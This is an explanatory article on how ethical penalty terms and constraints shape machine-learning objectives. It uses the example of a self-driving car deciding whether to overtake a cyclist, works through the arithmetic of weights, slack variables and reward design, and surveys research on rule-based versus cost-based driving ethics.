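# Ethical penalty terms in machine learning, with a self-driving car as the example

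## What is an ethical penalty term?

An ethical penalty term is an amount that engineers add to the number a machine-learning system minimises, and it grows with the harm the system's behaviour would do to people. A self-driving car that minimises only travel time will pass a cyclist as soon as passing is quickest. If the calculation also includes a penalty for endangering the cyclist, the car may slow down or wait. Alternatively, engineers can set a limit on expected harm and rule out every manoeuvre that exceeds it. Both techniques come from mathematical optimisation and can equally be used to reduce fuel consumption or jerky steering, so a penalty term is ethical only because it measures harm to people.

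Cyclists and pedestrians are vulnerable road users, meaning they have no vehicle body to protect them. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported 1,166 cyclist deaths and almost 50,000 injuries in traffic crashes in 2023. Overtaking from behind accounts for a disproportionate share of the severe cases, according to research cited in *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026).

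### Objectives, losses and rewards

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) divides an optimisation problem into three parts: the decisions open to the decision-maker, an objective and any constraints. For a car, the decisions are steering and speed over the next few seconds. The objective is the single number that training or planning is meant to minimise or maximise, such as total travel time. A constraint is a condition that the solution must meet, even if breaking it would improve the objective. For example, the car must stay on the paved road even where cutting across the verge would be shorter. Many constraints include a limit, meaning the level of something that they allow, such as a speed of 50 km/h or an amount of expected harm.

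Engineers call an objective a cost or a loss when smaller values are better, and a reward when larger values are better. "Loss" usually means a measure of error on training data. If a network predicts a steering angle of 4 degrees where the human driver steered 6, the squared-error loss for that example is 4. "Reward" is the term used in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A driving reward might give a point for every metre of progress and subtract a hundred for a collision. The difference in sign is a convention, so adding a penalty to a cost has the same effect as subtracting it from a reward.

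Reinforcement learning produces a policy, the learned rule that maps what the car observes to what it does (for example, if there is a cyclist ahead and the oncoming lane is occupied, brake gently). Many self-driving cars also have a planner, which scores candidate paths with a cost function and follows the one with the lowest cost. This cost function is also an objective, even if the planner learns nothing. A policy's objective is used only during training, whereas a planner minimises its cost function at every time step while the car is driving.

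A sensible driving objective has more than one term. Although car makers like to say that safety comes first, Laufer and colleagues observe that if safety were the only aim, the car would never move, since a parked car is safest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the usual reward as a weighted linear combination, which multiplies each of several measurements by a weight and adds the results. These measurements typically cover task completion, safety, efficiency and comfort. The survey also warns that too many terms become hard to tune and can send the learner conflicting signals. According to *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), most researchers have set the weights from expert knowledge.

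The core of what statisticians call regularisation is an added term that discourages some solutions. Its textbook use is to discourage needlessly complicated models, which tend to memorise their training data. Self-driving systems use such terms too. *Early Goal-Guided Multi-Scale Fusion for Real-Time Vision–Language Driving* (Patapati and Srinivasan, 2025) describes NovaDrive, a system trained to imitate expert drivers. Its loss includes a smoothness term, with a weight of 0.1, that grows when steering or speed changes sharply from one video frame to the next. Even a lightly weighted term like this can evidently alter how a car drives without much affecting whether it arrives. When the researchers removed it, the share of trips that reached their destination hardly moved (84% to 83%), but a score that also rewards short routes fell from 0.66 to 0.59.

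The smoothness term is a penalty term, meaning that it is added to the objective and grows with something undesired, in this case jerkiness. The 0.1 is its weight, a number fixed by hand that multiplies the term. An ethical penalty term has the same form but measures harm instead of jerkiness. Harm here means injury to a person, which engineers often score from 0 to 1.

### A weight or a limit

There are two basic ways to bring harm into the problem. The simpler is to add it up with everything else:

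**minimise: task cost + w × harm**

The task cost is whatever the system would minimise if harm did not matter, such as delay in seconds. The weight w is zero or positive. At zero, harm has no influence, and as w rises the system accepts a higher task cost to avoid the same amount of harm. If the task cost is delay, w is the most seconds of delay the system will accept to avoid one unit of harm. When the designer sets w before training and never changes it, the method is called fixed penalisation.

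The alternative keeps harm out of the sum:

**minimise: task cost, subject to harm ≤ limit**

Now the limit rules out some manoeuvres, and the system chooses the remaining one with the least delay, even if it is far more dangerous than another. The weighted sum, by contrast, counts all harm, but it allows any amount of harm if the time saved is large enough.

A limit and a weight are also different kinds of number for the designer to supply. A limit is in the same units as the harm, so anyone can check afterwards whether the car kept to it. A weight sets only the rate at which harm is traded against other aims, and the designer finds out how much harm results after solving the problem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, base much of their case against fixed penalisation in deep learning on this difference. They object to penalties for requirements that are meant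 to be non-negotiable, but think a penalty may well be the better choice for a soft preference, a regulariser or one aim among several. Mathematics cannot settle whether a cyclist's safety is one aim among several or a non-negotiable requirement, and the choice resembles the old dispute in ethics between weighing outcomes and following rules.

### Where the term sits in a car

An ethical penalty term is most transparent in a planner's cost function, because the planner calculates it while the car is driving and engineers can inspect it for each path. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that generates many candidate paths and calculates the risk each would impose on every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision times the harm it would do, which the planner estimates from quantities such as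 speed, mass and angle of impact. The cost of a path is the sum of a risk cost, a comfort cost and a mobility cost that favours reaching the destination quickly. The car starts along the path with the lowest cost, and the planner repeats the process one time step later.

The same planner also has a "maximum acceptable risk". Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a car behind a group of cyclists. Overtaking would exceed the limit and staying behind would not, so the car stays behind, however much time it loses. The planner sets the limit aside only when no path meets its requirements. It then drops comfort and mobility from the sum and takes the path with the lowest risk cost. Some such fallback is unavoidable because a car at speed has to do something. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent planner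 that uses a weight to balance the cost of risk against the car's travel efficiency. The user can choose whether that risk is the car's own, other people's or an average of the two.

In reinforcement learning, the natural place for an ethical penalty term is the reward, and most of the research on ethics has focused there. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews the literature up to the start of that year and sorts it by the part of the learning system that researchers altered. It lists 22 works under the reward function, 8 under the policy, and only 3 under constrained or safe reinforcement learning, which uses limits.

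*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent example of a reward with an ethical term. The component it describes takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and chooses between keeping course, swerving left and swerving right. Its reward is 0.3 times a score for basic safety rules plus 0.7 times a score from a model of human moral judgements. The designers can also add an explicit ethical term, which is off by default. One version of this term is a penalty proportional to the number of pedestrians the car would hit. Another subtracts 100 whenever the car swerves into a pedestrian. Mbrice and colleagues chose 100 because it is far larger than any reward the system could earn, so in practice this penalty is a prohibition.

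Reinforcement learning can also use an explicit limit, where the learner looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected cost stays below a stated level. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) sets out this formulation for driving. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the cost to represent harm and tests limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0. It also trains a comparison system with the same cost included in its reward, which makes it one of the few studies to compare the two approaches directly.

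For networks that learn by imitating human drivers, the penalty term goes into the training loss, and the reason for adding it is at first practical. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network for the self-driving company Waymo on about 30 million examples of human driving, but with imitation alone it would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it. The examples came from good drivers, so they contained no collisions for the network to learn to avoid. The researchers created some by shifting recorded paths off course, and added a collision loss that measures how far the car's predicted position overlaps with the positions of other road users. One weight multiplies the imitation losses, and another multiplies the collision loss and related terms, such as one for leaving the road. NovaDrive's loss also has a collision term, which projects the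 car's movement one second ahead and adds a penalty, with a weight of 0.05, if the path meets an obstacle. Patapati and Srinivasan kept both of their added weights small so that the extra terms would not outweigh the learning of correct paths.

These collision terms resemble an ethical penalty, but they do not measure harm. NovaDrive's penalty applies to any obstacle, whether a bollard or a child. ChauffeurNet's collision loss adds up overlapping pixels on a map seen from above. A pedestrian covers fewer pixels than a lorry, so the formula, taken literally, penalises driving over a pedestrian less than driving into a lorry. The loss was meant to teach a network to keep clear of things, and it was reasonable for that purpose. To make such a term ethical, somebody has to replace the overlap with an estimate of the harm the collision would do to a person.

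### A car behind a cyclist

Most public argument about the ethics of self-driving cars concerns unavoidable crashes in which the car must choose whom to harm. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) treats such cases as too rare to be much use and studies an everyday one, a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same scene from a real case in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta met a cyclist on a road with double solid yellow lines.

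In the 2025 simulation, a car with an ordinary controller followed the cyclist the whole way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The researchers then added a supervising module that scores, from 0 to 1, how well the car is serving the driver, the cyclist and the authorities who make the traffic rules. After 11.5 seconds the driver's score had dropped below the threshold of 0.7, which triggered a new plan. The car crossed briefly into the opposite lane, overtook the cyclist, and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The scores for lane discipline and for the cyclist's safety and comfort both dipped when the car passed. But following also had a drawback because, under the model's assumptions, a cyclist dislikes having a car close behind for more than about five seconds.

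The running example is a simplified version of this encounter. The car can pass at once, pass slowly, or wait until the road widens. The numbers are invented and small enough for mental arithmetic.

| Option | Delay | Expected harm | Total cost if w = 0.5 | Total cost if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at once | 0 s | 10 units | 5 | 20 |
| Pass slowly | 6 s | 6 units | 9 | 18 |
| Wait until the road widens | 10 s | 1 unit | 10.5 | 12 |

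One unit is one expected serious injury per million such encounters. "Expected" means an average over many repetitions, so if cars passed immediately in a million encounters like this one, about ten cyclists would be seriously injured. In any single encounter, a serious injury is very unlikely whatever the car does. Even waiting carries a risk of one unit, since a car can run into a cyclist from behind.

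The task cost is the delay in seconds, and the total is the delay plus w times the harm. The car chooses the option with the lowest total, which is passing at once when w is 0.5 and waiting when w is 2. If the designer instead limits harm to 6 units, the car can't pass at once, and it passes slowly because that takes less time than waiting. If the limit is 5 units, the car must wait.

The car switches from overtaking to waiting at some value of w between 0.5 and 2, but the formula gives no reason to prefer one value over another. It is also unclear whether a weight is the right tool, because the slow pass, the sort of compromise many human drivers would choose, came out best under a limit of 6 units but under neither of the weights. The table supplies the figures 10, 6 and 1, whereas a real car would have to estimate them while moving, from what its sensors detect of one cyclist on one stretch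 of road.

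## How does a penalty change what the car learns to do?

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and training changes those numbers in many small steps. At each step the training procedure calculates the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how fast the objective would rise if that parameter went up slightly. It then moves each parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the objective. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so a penalty term adds its own gradient to that of the task:

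**gradient of the objective = gradient of the task cost + w × gradient of harm**

The harm part of each update pushes the policy towards less harm, and doubling w doubles the push.

### The speed of a pass

Suppose the car will pass the cyclist and has to learn only its speed, v metres per second. It takes 100/v seconds to cover 100 metres. Let the expected harm be 0.01v³ units. This invented formula gives 10 units at 10 m/s, matching the figure for passing at once in the running example.

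**cost = 100/v + w × 0.01v³**

**slope = −100/v² + w × 0.03v²**

At 10 m/s with w = 1, the task contributes −1 to the slope, because going faster would save time, and the harm contributes +3, for a total of 2. The procedure multiplies this by a step size, here 0.5, and subtracts the result from the speed, which falls to 9 m/s. The next two updates bring it to 8.4 and 8.1, and it settles at about 7.6, where the two slopes cancel. Without the penalty, the slope at 10 m/s would have been −1, and the first update would have raised the speed to 10.5.

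The slopes cancel when v⁴ = 3,333/w, so the best speed is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 16 halves the best speed to 3.8 m/s, which doubles the time to 26 seconds and cuts the harm to an eighth, from 4.4 units to 0.55. A different harm formula would give a different relation, but there is no general reason for behaviour to change in proportion to the weight.

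A large weight can also upset the training itself. At 10 m/s with w = 16 the slope is 47, and a step size of 0.5 would take the speed to −13.5 m/s, which is fast reversing. The remedy is to use smaller steps or to cap the gradient. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, cap its overall size at 0.5. (In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the cars in a simulation.)

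Gradient descent uses only the slope of the harm term, and a penalty that is 1 in a collision and 0 everywhere else is flat except at the jump, so it gives almost no guidance. Some planners therefore smooth the jump. *Optimization-Based Path-Planning for Connected and non-Connected Automated Vehicles* (Typaldos, Papageorgiou and Papamichail, 2021) describes a planner that minimises a sum with eight weights, one of which multiplies a collision term that rises as the car nears another vehicle. In one dimension the term is 1/(1 + (x/a)^p), where x is the distance and a marks the edge of the zone to avoid. With p = 18, a value used in the paper's illustrations, the term is 0.87 just inside the zone (at 0.9a), 0.15 just outside it (at 1.1a) and below 0.001 at 1.5a. A smaller p would give the planner a slope to follow from further away, but it would also push the car away from vehicles that pose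 no danger.

### Where the choice flips

Raising the penalty weight w can change the car's speed gradually, but it switches the car from passing to waiting abruptly. In the running example, the car passes immediately at w = 0.5 and waits at w = 2. The two options have the same loss when 10w = 10 + w, so w = 10/9, or about 1.11. At that weight, passing slowly has a loss of 12.7, compared with 11.1 for the other two. A later section explains why passing slowly is not the best option at any weight.

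Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1.1 therefore does not change what the car does, but raising it from 1.1 to 1.2 cuts the expected harm from 10 units to 1. An engineer who tried only a few values below the flip might well conclude that the penalty has no effect. The position of the flip also depends on the harm estimates. If the car estimated that passing at once would cause 9 units of harm instead of 10, the flip would move to w = 1.25, and a car with a weight of 1.2 would pass at once.

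A planner compares the totals. A learned policy usually gives each action a probability, which gradient descent can adjust. If the car has only the two extreme options and waits with probability p, its expected cost is p(10 + w) + (1 − p)10w, and the slope with respect to p is 10 − 9w. At w = 2 the slope is −8, so training raises p until the car almost always waits. At w = 1.1 the slope is only 0.1, so the policy moves towards passing, but so slowly that random variation between practice trips can easily hide the difference in cost.

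### Penalties that come rarely or late

In reinforcement learning, the system usually has no formula for how traffic will respond, so it cannot directly calculate how a change in its driving would change the harm. It drives in a simulator, adds up its rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a higher total than it predicted. A penalty affects training only through the trips on which the car incurs it.

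Most driving rewards penalise a crash only when it happens. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls such penalties sparse and lists about 70 studies that use them for collisions. It lists only three that use a dense penalty for being close to an obstacle, which can apply at every time step. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses both kinds. The car loses 50 points for a collision and gains 100 for reaching the goal, and at each step it can also lose points for being too near another vehicle. This loss is zero at distances above 0.5 on the paper's scale, rises to 0.6 points at 0.4 and reaches 2.7 points at 0.1.

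The car learns little from a sparse penalty, as the running example shows. Passing at once causes ten serious injuries per million encounters. A learner that practised the manoeuvre 100,000 times in a faithful simulator would cause one injury on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would cause none. In that case it would experience only the time saved, and raising w would not help, because w would be multiplying zero. If an injury did occur, the penalty would be enormous, and training would make the car less likely to repeat whatever it happened to do on that trip.

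A planner that calculates risk in advance avoids this problem because its penalty for every pass includes some expected harm. Reinforcement learning can do much the same by penalizing estimated danger at every step, or it can train more often on the rare dangerous events. *REAP* (2026), a system for automated parking, bases its collision penalty on predicted collisions instead of using the usual fixed penalty, and adds a softer penalty for driving too close to obstacles.

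A drawback of dense penalties is that they often target something other than harm. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications and found that at least 13 rewarded or penalised a way of driving instead of its outcome. One penalised lane changes, which discourages the car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

Delay weakens a penalty too. Reinforcement learning normally discounts the future, multiplying each reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every time step before it arrives. Cornelisse and colleagues use a factor of 0.99 with ten steps per second, so a penalty ten seconds ahead counts for 37% of its full size and one thirty seconds ahead for 5%. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) gives the example of a robot on a shelf. The fatal mistake is crossing the edge, but the penalty comes only when the robot hits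 the ground, so the smallest penalty that keeps it on the shelf grows exponentially with the time it would spend falling. At a factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, every ten seconds of delay multiplies the necessary penalty by about 2.7. A car that pulls out to overtake would hit the cyclist within a few seconds, so discounting has little effect there. It matters more for early choices that commit the car to a dangerous position much later.

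### Too low a weight

If the weight on crashes is too low, the policy that earns the most reward is one that crashes. Knox and colleagues checked for this by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. They could do the calculation for nine published reward functions (one of them for a racing game), and under seven of these the car that crashed scored higher.

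Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before parking became the better option. The same question can be asked of the terminal rewards in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. The car earns 25 points for arriving, loses 10 for hitting another vehicle, and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. If parking scores zero and nothing else counts, driving is the better choice unless the chance of hitting a cyclist exceeds 62.5%. That system also has a separate cost for harm, so it does not rely on these numbers alone. But even the strictest of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues examined would make driving better than parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

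A car can learn to avoid collisions even when the penalty for one is smaller than the reward for reaching its goal. Cornelisse and colleagues gave their simulated cars 1 point for reaching the goal and took away 0.75 for a collision, after which a car could carry on. A car that crashed once and still arrived therefore scored 0.25, more than if it had stayed put. Yet on average, only 0.44% of cars collided in scenes that were not used in training. Presumably, a car in those scenes could nearly always reach its goal without a collision, and when safety interferes so little with reaching the goal, even a small penalty weight is enough.

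Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, measured the effect of the weight more directly. They trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and gave each one its own crash weight, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The policy received the weight as an input, so a single network learned to drive at every weight. Pairs in which both cars had weights below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one car with a weight below 0.1 was involved in 49% of collisions, though only about a fifth of pairs would include one if the weights were drawn evenly.

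The effect also levelled off. Cars left the road more often when a similar weight, for hitting the road border, was very low, but raising it above 0.25 made no visible difference.

Raising a weight cannot fix a penalty that measures the wrong thing. Sisask and colleagues modelled each traffic light as a line across the lane and penalised the car for crossing it on red. In about 16% of the red-light violations they inspected, the car had driven round the end of the line through the oncoming lane and received no penalty. They had set every weight to its maximum for these tests, and a higher one would only have made the detour more attractive.

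### Too high a weight

The opposite failure is a car that does not move. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares a dozen driving rewards in CARLA, a widely used simulator. With a reward of −1 for a crash and 0 for everything else, the car crashed in only 8% of episodes, but it covered an average of 14 metres in each. A reward that added incentives for speed, lane-keeping and smooth steering produced the fastest car in the comparison, at 25 km/h, and it crashed in 29% of episodes. A penalty of 1 is tiny, but the crash-only reward had no other term to offset it. A penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the other terms, so making another term too small can cause the same failure. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) warns that too small a weight on the desired speed can leave the car crawling or stationary.

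Standing still is sometimes the best policy under the objective. In the speed example it never is, because 100/v grows without limit as the car slows down. But a simulated trip usually ends after a fixed time, which caps the total for a car that doesn't move at, say, 30 seconds. At w = 1, the lowest total for a pass is 17.5, so the car drives. At w = 16, it is 35, so standing still gives a lower total. The change comes at a weight of about 8.5, where the best speed drops from 4.4 m/s to zero.

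In other cases driving would score better, but the car doesn't learn to do it. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that early in training the car acts at random, so it hits things far more often than it reaches its goal. Nearly everything it tries ends in a penalty, so training makes actions such as accelerating less probable, and the car freezes before it has learned to steer. They suggest making the policy try a wider range of actions, or removing a car from the scene when it crashes, so that it loses the chance of the goal reward but receives no penalty. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) subtracts a constant 0.1 from the reward at each step to keep the car moving. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small crash weight and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. This has the advantage that training ends with the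 objective the designer intended.

Roboticists call a related difficulty the freezing robot problem. In its original form, described in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot predicts so cautiously where people might walk that no path remains open. Better prediction alone does not solve the problem, because people in a crowd make room for one another and the robot has to count on some of that cooperation. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) adds that once pedestrians learn that a vehicle always yields, they can step in front of it whenever they like. A penalty weight that worked well in simulation may therefore be too high on a real street.

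### Ethics shaping

All these penalties require the designer to list the harms in advance. Wu and Lin (2018) tried to avoid this in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* by penalising the learner for departing from human behaviour. They assumed that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever their goals.

The method compares how likely the learner is to take each action in a given situation with how likely a human is to take it. It measures the difference between these two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they match. If the learner is more likely than humans to take an action, and humans almost never take it, the learner receives a penalty equal to a weight times the divergence. If humans strongly favour an action that the learner neglects, the learner receives a bonus for taking it.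 Otherwise there is no penalty or bonus. Suppose humans drive over an injured animal 5% of the time and steer round it 95% of the time. A learner that drives over it 60% of the time has a divergence of 1.14, and one that does so 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.02, so the penalty shrinks as the learner's behaviour gets closer to that of humans.

In the driving test, the car moved faster than the surrounding traffic and could go straight or steer into a neighbouring lane. Injured cats, which stood in for injured people, lay in some of the lanes. The car lost 20 points for hitting another car and earned 0.5 for driving straight, but the reward had no term for hitting cats. Over 150 runs, Wu and Lin found that learners with ethics shaping hit significantly fewer cats than learners without it, with no significant difference in reward or car collisions.

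The result is weaker than it sounds, because the human data was synthetic. Wu and Lin generated it with a rule that put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding collisions, so the data already contained the ethical instruction. The test shows that a learner can pick up a rule from examples without losing much performance, but not that ordinary driving records contain the right rules. Many drivers pass cyclists too closely, and a method that penalises only what humans almost never do would let the car do the same. Wu and Lin also made the comparison easy by testing against a learner with no ethical component. Vishwanath and colleagues found that such comparisons are common in the field, where research teams rarely share test settings.

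Later work has based the penalty on real human driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then trained a second policy by self-play with a KL penalty (weight 0.075) for departing from the first. Unlike Wu and Lin's penalty, this one applies in every situation. In tests with recorded human traffic, the share of trips in which the car caused a collision fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, although the car left the road more often (1.4%, up from 0.6%). It also kept larger gaps, gave way at junctions and took 64 time steps to finish a trip instead of 38. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a similar method with a large model of human driving. Neither project presents its penalty as ethical, but both reduce the need to write down every rule of considerate driving.

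Other researchers kept the explicit ethical penalty and looked for a principled way to set its weight. *ROSARL* (2023) tries to find the smallest penalty at which the best policy also minimises the chance of reaching an unsafe state. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a related method, ethical embedding, which finds the smallest weight that guarantees the best achievable ethical score. In the running example, a weight just above 10/9 is enough, because waiting does the least harm of the three options. But if the car could also stay parked, with a delay of 30 seconds and no harm, the weight would have to exceed 20, and the car would never set off.

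## Should an ethical requirement be a cost or a rule?

A weight high enough to protect the cyclist in every situation may also prevent the car from driving at all. Designers can instead forbid some actions outright with a constraint. Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, two engineers at Stanford University, argued in 2016 that the choice between these methods mirrors a division in moral philosophy. A cost function works like consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, while a constraint works like deontology, which rules out some acts even when they would lead to better results.

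A planner with a cost function applies consequentialism quite literally, since it compares predicted results and picks the best. Constraints match deontology less exactly. A limit of 6 units of expected harm is mathematically a constraint, but it still applies to the results of the car's actions. A deontologist would be more likely to forbid a kind of act, such as steering at somebody.

Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, also uses virtue ethics, which is based on how a person of good character would act, to help set the weights on following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. She and Gerdes had earlier described an automated taxi that puts extra weight on a smooth ride, as a good chauffeur would, and an automated ambulance that leaves pedestrians extra room. Such comparisons can help a designer decide which weights should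 be higher, but not by how much.

### Why not use costs for everything?

A designer who wants one aim to far outrank another in a weighted sum has to give it a far larger weight, and Gerdes and Thornton warned that this causes mathematical problems. As in the speed example, a large weight calls for small steps, which slow progress on every other aim. Suppose a planner minimises 1,000,000 times the square of the car's intrusion into a safety gap, in metres, plus the square of its steering error. A step size of 0.0000005 removes the intrusion in one step but reduces the steering error by only a millionth per step, so halving that error takes about 700,000 steps. The planner that Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lexicographic Descent* takes 480 steps for each new plan. Better solvers can handle more unequal weights, but a large weight also magnifies measurement errors.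 A 3-centimetre error in measuring the gap changes the weighted sum by 900, which may be more than all the other terms together, and the car jerks the wheel in response.

Gerdes and Thornton compared the problem with very large penalties to Pascal's wager, in which the penalty for wrongly disbelieving in God is so great that even a small chance of incurring it outweighs everything else. If the penalty for a collision is a million times the penalty for a violent swerve, and there is a one in 100,000 chance that a shadow is a pedestrian, the expected penalty for not swerving is ten times the penalty for swerving, so the car swerves.

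Their other reason was that a weighted sum obscures what the designer means. It treats some number of sharp turns, perhaps a million, as being as bad as one collision. A designer who wants the car to avoid pedestrians however sharply it has to steer doesn't believe that. A constraint lets the designer state the priority directly, and it holds whenever the car can avoid the collision.

A rule still needs a confidence threshold, because the car is never certain of the facts to which the rule applies. Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, points out that a car about to cross a double yellow line may be 98% or 99.99% confident that the road is clear. Engineers have to decide in advance how much confidence is enough, and whether the car should need less to avoid a fallen pedestrian than to avoid a plastic bag. Once the threshold varies with what is at stake, the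 designer is again weighing one risk against another.

### When no action satisfies every rule

Constraints can also leave the car with no permitted option. In the running example, even waiting behind the cyclist carries 1 unit of expected harm, so a limit of 0.5 units rules out all three options. Mathematicians call such a problem infeasible. Each added constraint makes infeasibility more likely, and most of the conflicts are mundane, such as one between a rule against crossing the centre line and a rule against hitting the car in front.

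The usual remedy is a slack variable, an extra quantity s that measures how far the solution breaks the rule and adds a heavy cost for doing so:

**minimise: task cost + M × s, subject to harm ≤ limit + s and s ≥ 0**

With a limit of 5 units, waiting needs no slack, passing slowly needs 1 unit and passing at once needs 5. If M is 100, the total costs are 10, 106 and 500, so the car waits. It also waits for any other M above 4, so the designer hardly needs to think about the exact value.

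With a limit of 0.5 units, however, every option breaks the rule, and the slack for each is its harm minus 0.5. Subtracting the same amount from every option does not change which is best, so the car chooses exactly as it would under fixed penalisation with w = M, and its choice again changes at M = 10/9. The designer hoped to avoid choosing a weight, but still has to choose one for situations where the rule cannot be kept.

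A huge M is enough when only one rule applies, but when two rules conflict, the result depends on the ratio between their weights. Suppose the cyclist falls and the car can no longer stop. It can brake in its lane and hit the cyclist at 2 metres per second, or swerve and hit a parked car at 10. If slack is the speed of impact, with a weight of 100 for cyclists and 10 for vehicles, the penalty is 200 for hitting the cyclist and 100 for hitting the parked car, so the car swerves. If the designer raises the weight for vehicles to 30, the penalty for swerving rises to 300 and the car hits the cyclist. The weights always put cyclists before vehicles only if their ratio is larger than any ratio of impact speeds the car might face.

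Gerdes and Thornton accepted this and called the result a hybrid. The car follows rules until it reaches a dilemma, then weighs the violations against one another.

### Ranking the people the car might hit

For such dilemmas they proposed three rules, modelled on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics:

1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that collision would break rule 1.
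3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that collision would break rule 1 or 2.

Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Gerdes and Thornton replaced harm with collisions because a car can classify an object as a cyclist much more reliably than it can predict the cyclist's injuries. The change also means that the car does not have to sacrifice itself in an accident that would not otherwise have involved it. They conceded that their ranking of collisions would sometimes give a worse result overall, for instance by causing major property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They thought society might accept this in return for cars designed with a clear respect for human life.

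The harm can be worse than damaged property. Goodall imagines a pedestrian who suddenly appears in a two-lane tunnel, too close for the car to stop. A car that must avoid pedestrians no matter what would swerve, even into the path of an oncoming bus full of passengers. The three rules have the same flaw, because they rank a pedestrian above a vehicle, however many people are in it.

Gerdes later adopted a different principle, which avoids this result. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, including Gerdes, 2022) argues that a car owes a legal duty of care to every road user and may not breach its duty to one to resolve a conflict with another. If a cyclist swerves in front of the car, the car should do everything it can to avoid a collision without involving anyone else. In *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview published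 by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Gerdes asked why it would be acceptable to avoid a bicycle by swerving into a car whose driver was obeying the law. The 2016 ranking would have required that swerve if the car had no other way to miss the bicycle. The newer principle is closer to deontology and shares its usual drawback, because in that situation the car must hit the cyclist even if swerving would have done less harm.

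### A blocked lane

Traffic rules cause conflicts much more often than unavoidable crashes do. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder, where an obstacle blocked its lane. The car could stop, pass through the oncoming lane or pass on the shoulder. When they treated both lane boundaries as hard constraints, the car stopped and could not continue. Stopping may have been safest for that car, but the car and the obstacle then formed a larger obstacle for everyone behind.

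When the boundaries were soft constraints, the car drove round the obstacle. The penalty for crossing each boundary can depend on the road. Where overtaking is legal, the designer can set a low penalty for crossing the centre line and keep a hard constraint against hitting oncoming traffic. Where overtaking is illegal because drivers cannot see far enough ahead, the penalty for crossing the centre line should stay high, and the shoulder may be the better way round.

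Soft boundaries leave open how far the car should cross. Thornton tested several designs in a real car on an obstructed road with a double yellow line. In New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?*, she explained that a car which crosses the line as little as possible passes so close to the obstacle that it is "very uncomfortable" for a passenger. The car can instead cross farther and leave a wide gap. In HeraldNet's *What are the 'ethics' of self-driving cars?*, a reporter who watched one of Gerdes's test vehicles described the compromise. The vehicle approached sawhorses and traffic cones that represented a road crew, veered at the last moment and nearly hit the cones. Staying behind the line and crossing it with a wide gap are both sensible ways to drive, but the weighted sum produced a path between them that was worse than either.

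### Is traffic law a cost or a constraint?

Gerdes and Thornton concluded in 2016 that a car should treat collisions as forbidden and traffic law as a cost. They observed that human drivers already do this. People exceed the speed limit a little and cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked van, and other drivers expect this. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way junctions because they waited for everyone else to stop completely, which people rarely did. Goodall agreed, arguing that nobody wants to spend miles behind a cyclist because the car won't edge over the line.

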